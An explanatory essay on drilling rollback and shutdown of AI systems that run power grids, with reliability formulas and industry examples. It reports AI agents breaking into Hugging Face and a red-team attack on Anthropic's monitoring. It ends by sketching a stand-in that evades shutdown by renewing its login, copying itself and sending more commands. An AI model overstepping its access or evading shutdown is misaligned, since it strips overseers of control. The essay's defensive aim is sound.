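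Simple software can reduce the number of people needed. Suppose the old planning program can still handle the 70% of requests that are routine. The remaining 30% would need 12 operators working at the old speed, or 15 working at 80% of that speed. The utility could then handle everything with its 10 operators and only five reservists. If a utility has not yet cancelled its old software, keeping it up to date is probably the cheapest part of a fallback.

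## Routine testing of rollback and shutdown

A utility that has kept its old planning software and trained its reservists still can't be sure that either will work when the AI fails. People usually notice a fault in the main system quickly because they use it all day, but a standby can be out of order for months before anyone finds out.

Suppose a grid company's rollback path works in January. In March, the engineers' login for old releases expires. In May, the company changes the format of its battery data, and the old model can't read the new one. In July, the only engineer who has carried out a rollback takes another job. The AI balances the grid normally throughout, so no alarm goes off.

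In January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software code, deleted the company's main database by mistake. According to GitLab's account, its backup program was too old for the database and had been failing for some time, but the mail system had rejected the program's warning emails. GitLab recovered from a copy that an engineer happened to have made about six hours earlier for other work, but it lost the changes made since then.

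Safeguards can also decay without any single failure. Carlucci and colleagues found that ordinary variation in daily work can gradually make an AI company's safeguards less well calibrated and less independent of one another. The companies' published frameworks describe controls on access and permitted commands, but not who updates the rules behind them. Reviewers check each change on its own, so nobody may notice that 50 small exceptions have added up to a large one.

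### Four kinds of test

Tests of a standby range from a conversation to running the whole service on it. For the AI that balances a grid, they might look like this:

| Test | What the grid company does | What success proves |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion exercise | Managers and operators talk through an imaginary failure | People know who decides, whom to call and where the instructions are |
| Restore in a copy | Engineers load last month's complete release on separate computers and give it yesterday's data | The old version starts, reads current data and produces sensible targets |
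| Partial live switchover | The fallback sends targets to a tenth of the power stations for an hour on a quiet night | Real commands reach real equipment, and staff can switch back |
| Full live switchover | The fallback runs the whole grid through an evening peak | The fallback can do the entire job |

Discussion exercises prove the least, but they take only a few hours and can expose basic gaps. Carlucci and colleagues found that the published frameworks specify who may expand a deployment before an audit, but not who may scale one back. They also don't specify who may pause a system. Companies may have assigned these powers internally, and an exercise would show within minutes whether the staff on duty know who holds them. The questions Feldgoise and colleagues list for choosing a shutdown mechanism would make a good script.

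Restoring an earlier release in a copy of the system carries little risk, so engineers can automate the test and run it every night. But the copy may have spare chips that the live service lacks, and its commands don't reach any power stations.

Chemical plants have a close equivalent of the partial switchover. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Imperfect Proof-Testing* describes tests that move an emergency shutdown valve 15% or 20% of the way towards closed. Without interrupting production, these tests usually show whether the valve is stuck, but not whether it would leak when fully closed. Closing it completely often means shutting down the plant, which is expensive and adds the risks of stopping and restarting.

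### What to measure

A drill is more useful if staff record times and errors instead of just a pass or a fail. The results of a live switchover might look like this:

| Measure | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decide, from the first wrong target | 5 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Time to restore, from the decision | 15 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Service kept | No unplanned power cuts | None |
| Errors after return to the AI | No lost or repeated commands | Three repeated commands |

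The software met its limit easily, but the whole handover took 23 minutes instead of 20 because operators hesitated. A clearer rule about when to switch might help more than faster computers would. To measure how long operators take to decide, the organisers have to introduce a realistic fault and let the operators find it. A drill that begins with an instruction to switch to the fallback leaves out the stage that took Cloudflare's engineers the longest in November 2025.

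The errors after return matter because the AI may resume with an outdated record and repeat commands that went out during the drill.

DeBardeleben recommends testing the whole chain of controls around an AI agent. Testers would propose a risky change to see whether the monitor catches it, and give the agent unclear permission to see whether it stops. They would also let a wrongly approved change through, and check whether rollback still works under stress.

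### The chance that a standby fails

Safety engineers measure a standby system by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it doesn't work when someone needs it. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD* sets out the simplest calculation for industrial safety systems. The calculation assumes that hidden faults arise at random at a constant rate λ, that tests take place at intervals of τ, and that each test finds every fault, which staff then repair.

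At a time t after a test, the chance that the standby has a fault is 1 − e^(−λt). If the emergency comes at a random moment, the probability of failure on demand is the average of this over the interval:

(1/τ) ∫₀^τ (1 − e^(−λt)) dt = 1 − (1 − e^(−λτ))/(λτ) ≈ λτ/2

The approximation works when faults are rare compared with tests. A fault then arises, on average, halfway through an interval and stays hidden for the other half. With one hidden fault every two years (λ = 0.5 a year), the results are:

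| Time between tests | Probability of failure on demand | Approximation λτ/2 |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 2% | 2% |
| Three months | 6% | 6% |
| One year | 21% | 25% |
| Two years | 37% | 50% |

Nobody seems to have measured λ, the rate at which hidden faults develop, for the rollback of an AI system. In one of Lundteigen and Rausand's examples, a safety component develops a hidden fault about once every 57 years. A rollback path probably breaks far more often, because engineers keep changing the software and data around it.

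A company can estimate λ from its own tests, but this takes time. Four successful quarterly tests in a row are only weak evidence that the standby is reliable. If faults arose three times a year, all four tests would still succeed 5% of the time, even though the probability of failure on demand would be about 30%.

A second fallback helps a great deal if its faults are independent of the first one's. If staff test both at the same time, the chance that neither works is about (λτ)²/3, or 0.5% with quarterly tests. But if a tenth of faults affect both fallbacks, for example because they share a login service, the chance doubles to about 1%. In an example from Lundteigen and Rausand with three sensors, shared faults account for about 87% of the probability of failure, even though only a tenth of faults are shared. Removing a shared part is therefore often better than adding a third fallback.

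### Faults that a test can't find

In practice, tests miss some faults, partly because staff can't safely reproduce an emergency. *Testing and Maintenance*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, gives the example of fire detectors on an offshore platform, which nobody wants to test by starting a fire. A fault that tests can't reveal may stay hidden for the system's whole life, unless an emergency exposes it or someone overhauls the system.

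Let θ be the share of faults that the regular test can find, and L the time until an overhaul or replacement. The probability of failure on demand is then roughly:

θλτ/2 + (1 − θ)λL/2

Suppose the grid company restores its old release in a copy of the system every month, this test finds 80% of faults, and the company will replace the whole system after five years. With λ = 0.5, the probability of failure averages about 23% over those five years, slightly worse than with a complete test once a year. Weekly tests would reduce it only to 22%, because nearly all the risk comes from faults the test misses. Adding one full live switchover a year to the monthly tests would reduce it to about 6%. A company that already runs a partial test often will usually gain more from an occasional full test than from running the partial one more often.

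### The cheapest interval

Choosing the interval between tests involves the same trade-off as choosing the length of a permission. Let c be the cost of a test, D the number of times a year that the company needs the standby, and H the harm if it fails. The expected yearly cost is about:

c/τ + DHλτ/2

The slope of this total, −c/τ² + DHλ/2, is zero at the cheapest interval:

τ = √(2c/(DHλ))

Bentley, which sells maintenance software, lists the same four inputs for its version of the calculation. *Optimal test interval for a monotone safety system* (Aven, 2009) covers the harder case of a system with many components and includes the cost of repairs and downtime.

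Suppose that a test costs $50,000, the company needs to roll back once every five years (D = 0.2), a failed rollback costs $20 million and λ is 0.5. The cheapest interval is then about 2.7 months:

| Time between tests | Yearly cost of tests | Expected yearly harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | $600,000 | $82,000 | $682,000 |
| 2.7 months | $224,000 | $215,000 | $439,000 |
| Three months | $200,000 | $240,000 | $440,000 |
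| One year | $50,000 | $852,000 | $902,000 |

The total is almost the same at three months as at 2.7, so the company could test every quarter. Instrumentation Tools' *Proof testing* gives a rule of thumb that the interval between tests should be about a tenth of the average time between faults. That would be 2.4 months here, but the rule ignores the costs of tests and failures.

Automatic checks can make live tests less urgent. *Predicting the Optimum Routine Test Interval for Protective Relays* (Kumm, Weber and colleagues, 1995) found that the relays that disconnect faulty power lines need routine tests much less often if they continuously test themselves. The researchers worked for a company that makes such relays, but their logic is sound. If a nightly check of logins and old releases finds 80% of faults, live tests are needed only for the other 20%. For those tests, λ falls to 0.1 and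 the best interval rises from 2.7 months to six.

### Results from industries that test

The emergency diesel generators at US nuclear plants are among the best-documented backup systems. Plants normally start each one every month and run it under load for at least an hour. Eide, Wierman and colleagues (2007), in *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events at U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power Plants*, estimate that a generator has about a 0.5% chance of failing to start, about a 0.3% chance of failing in its first hour under load, and just under a 0.1% chance of failing in each later hour. Over a 24-hour power cut, the total chance of failure is nearly 3%, and about two-thirds of that comes after the first hour, when a monthly test may already have ended. Plants therefore also run each generator for 24 hours every 18 to 24 months. A grid company that tests its fallback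 for only an hour could likewise miss problems that appear overnight, such as a full disk or exhausted operators.

Google runs company-wide disaster exercises that last several days, and they have exposed faults that software tests would not have found. *Weathering the Unexpected* (2012), by Kripa Krishnan, who ran the programme, describes a test of the emergency communications plan in which only one person found the plan and joined the right conference call. In the next exercise, more than 100 people tried to join, and the line could hold only 40. In another exercise, a data centre had to buy diesel for its generators without help from headquarters. Staff didn't know where to find the procedure for emergency spending, so an employee offered to put the six-figure bill on a personal credit card.

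Netflix built a program called Chaos Monkey that switches off its servers at random during working hours, so that engineers have to design services that survive the loss. Chaos Monkey didn't protect Netflix on Christmas Eve 2012, when a fault in an Amazon service affected a whole region and interrupted streaming for many customers. Netflix then spread its service over several regions and began to practise losing one of them. In September 2015, another regional fault at Amazon caused what Netflix called a brief blip. The company credited its exercises, although having a second region must have helped too. Engineers also learned from the exercises which steps were slow. By 2018, according to Amjith Ramanujam of Netflix, they had cut the time to leave a region from 45 minutes to seven.

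EU financial firms have to test their recovery plans, but the public learns little about the results. In 2024 the European Central Bank asked 109 banks how they would recover from a cyberattack that damaged the databases of their core systems, and 28 of them also had to carry out an actual recovery test. The central bank concluded that banks had plans but needed to improve them. It gave detailed findings to each bank privately, so outsiders can't tell how many met their own targets for recovery time.

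All these organisations chose or had to test seriously, and then published something about it. Their experience shows that tests find faults, but it can't show how much an average company would gain from testing.

### AI drills

No AI company or utility appears to have published the results of a planned shutdown or rollback drill on a live AI service in 2025 or 2026. The closest example may be QGTM's *Kill-Switch Fire Drill* (2026), which concerns a trading system. In April 2026 an automated agent ran 19 software tests in 0.87 seconds, all of which passed. For example, they checked that one level of restriction halves the size of positions and that the highest level blocks every trade. Such tests are useful after each code change, but they don't show whether the system would stop a real order on its way to an exchange, or how long a person would take to decide.

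Governments and researchers have held discussion exercises on AI incidents, but the two described here did not require anyone to stop a working system. CISA's first exercise on AI incidents simulated a cyberattack on an AI-enabled system and lasted four hours, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*. In RAND's exercise, participants played senior US security officials who had to recommend a response to an AI crisis. RAND reported on four runs of one scenario.

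AI companies have had to pause their systems in response to real incidents. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It restored limited code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed the other workloads one at a time, and a significant number were still paused on 18 August. OpenAI also stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents of its own (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a separate case in which the company paused access to a long-running model after limited internal use revealed failures that its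 tests had missed.

These pauses show that the companies can stop research and restart it gradually. They provide little evidence about critical infrastructure, because no hospital or power grid depended on the paused systems. OpenAI's account also omits the time between the decision and the last model stopping, which a drill would normally record. Its new procedure aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting a problem, in addition to the 30 minutes they have to rule out a false alarm. A drill would show whether staff can meet those limits.

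Analysts who studied the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index found in December 2025 that none of the eight large AI companies it covers had produced a testable plan for keeping control of highly capable AI (Euronews, 2025). OpenAI has at least set time limits that testers can check.

### Outages caused by tests

The 1986 Chernobyl disaster happened during a test of standby power. Operators wanted to find out whether a slowing turbine could run the cooling pumps until the emergency generators took over, and they had disabled some of the reactor's protection for the test.

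On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for about six hours. According to *More details about the October 4 outage* by Santosh Janardhan, Facebook's head of infrastructure, engineers had issued a command to check the capacity of the network that links the company's data centres, and it disconnected the whole network. An auditing tool should have blocked the command but failed because of a bug. Facebook had often run drills for losing a data centre or a region, but never for losing the entire network. The drills still helped staff bring services back without overloading the power supply.

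Tests can also wear equipment out. US nuclear plants once had to test a generator more often if it kept failing, sometimes as often as every three days. In 1984 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission concluded that so many fast cold starts were damaging the generators' engines, and it moved to reduce the number of starts. Software doesn't wear out like this, but a rollback drill can corrupt data or leave a temporary permission in place.

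The interval formula can include this danger. If a live switchover has a 1% chance of causing $20 million of harm, each test costs an extra $200,000 on average. This raises the total cost per test from $50,000 to $250,000 and lengthens the best interval from 2.7 months to six. If the nightly check also finds 80% of faults, the best interval is about 13 months. These results support frequent tests on a copy of the system and a full live switchover roughly once a year.

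A company can reduce the danger by testing when demand is low, starting with a few power stations, and deciding in advance what would end the test. It should also keep the AI running in the background, ready to take over again, and leave the grid's automatic protection switched on.

### Announced tests and hostile timing

If staff know a test is coming, they may renew the expired login the day before. The standby then works, but the company underestimates how often it breaks. Suppose staff fix three-quarters of faults just before each test without recording them. The records will show only a quarter of the true fault rate, and a company that relies on them will test half as often as it should. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission warned plants about a similar practice in 1997, when it found that some had adjusted or exercised equipment shortly before testing it.

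Surprise tests give more realistic results than announced ones. Some large EU financial firms must undergo simulated attacks in which hired testers attack live systems and only a few people at the firm know about it. Surprise is riskier on a power grid, where an operator who mistakes a drill for a real emergency might disconnect customers. A reasonable compromise is to tell the control room that a drill will take place sometime that month, and to have someone present who can call it off.

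The formulas also assume that emergencies happen at random, but an attacker can choose when to cause one. With quarterly tests and λ = 0.5, the average probability of failure is 6%, but it reaches 12% just before each test. An attacker who knows the schedule can wait until then. The company can prevent this by testing on a random day in each quarter. Some gaps between tests then become longer, which raises the average to about 7%.

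An attacker may also break the standby deliberately, in which case λ no longer matters. Zetter reported that the hackers who cut off power in Ukraine in 2015 had reconfigured the backup power supplies of two control centres, so that operators lost their own electricity during the attack. Regular tests still make this harder, since the attacker has to sabotage the standby after one test and strike before the next. The company can make it harder still by checking the standby's settings every day from a system the attacker is unlikely to control.

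Hiring people to attack the safeguards gives better evidence here than a fault rate does. Axios reports that METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which have since been fixed. A shutdown drill may need an attacker in the AI's place, because a drill with a model that stops when told to shows only that the switch works on a compliant model. Testers could replace the model with a program that tries to renew its login, start a copy of itself and send one more command to the power stations.
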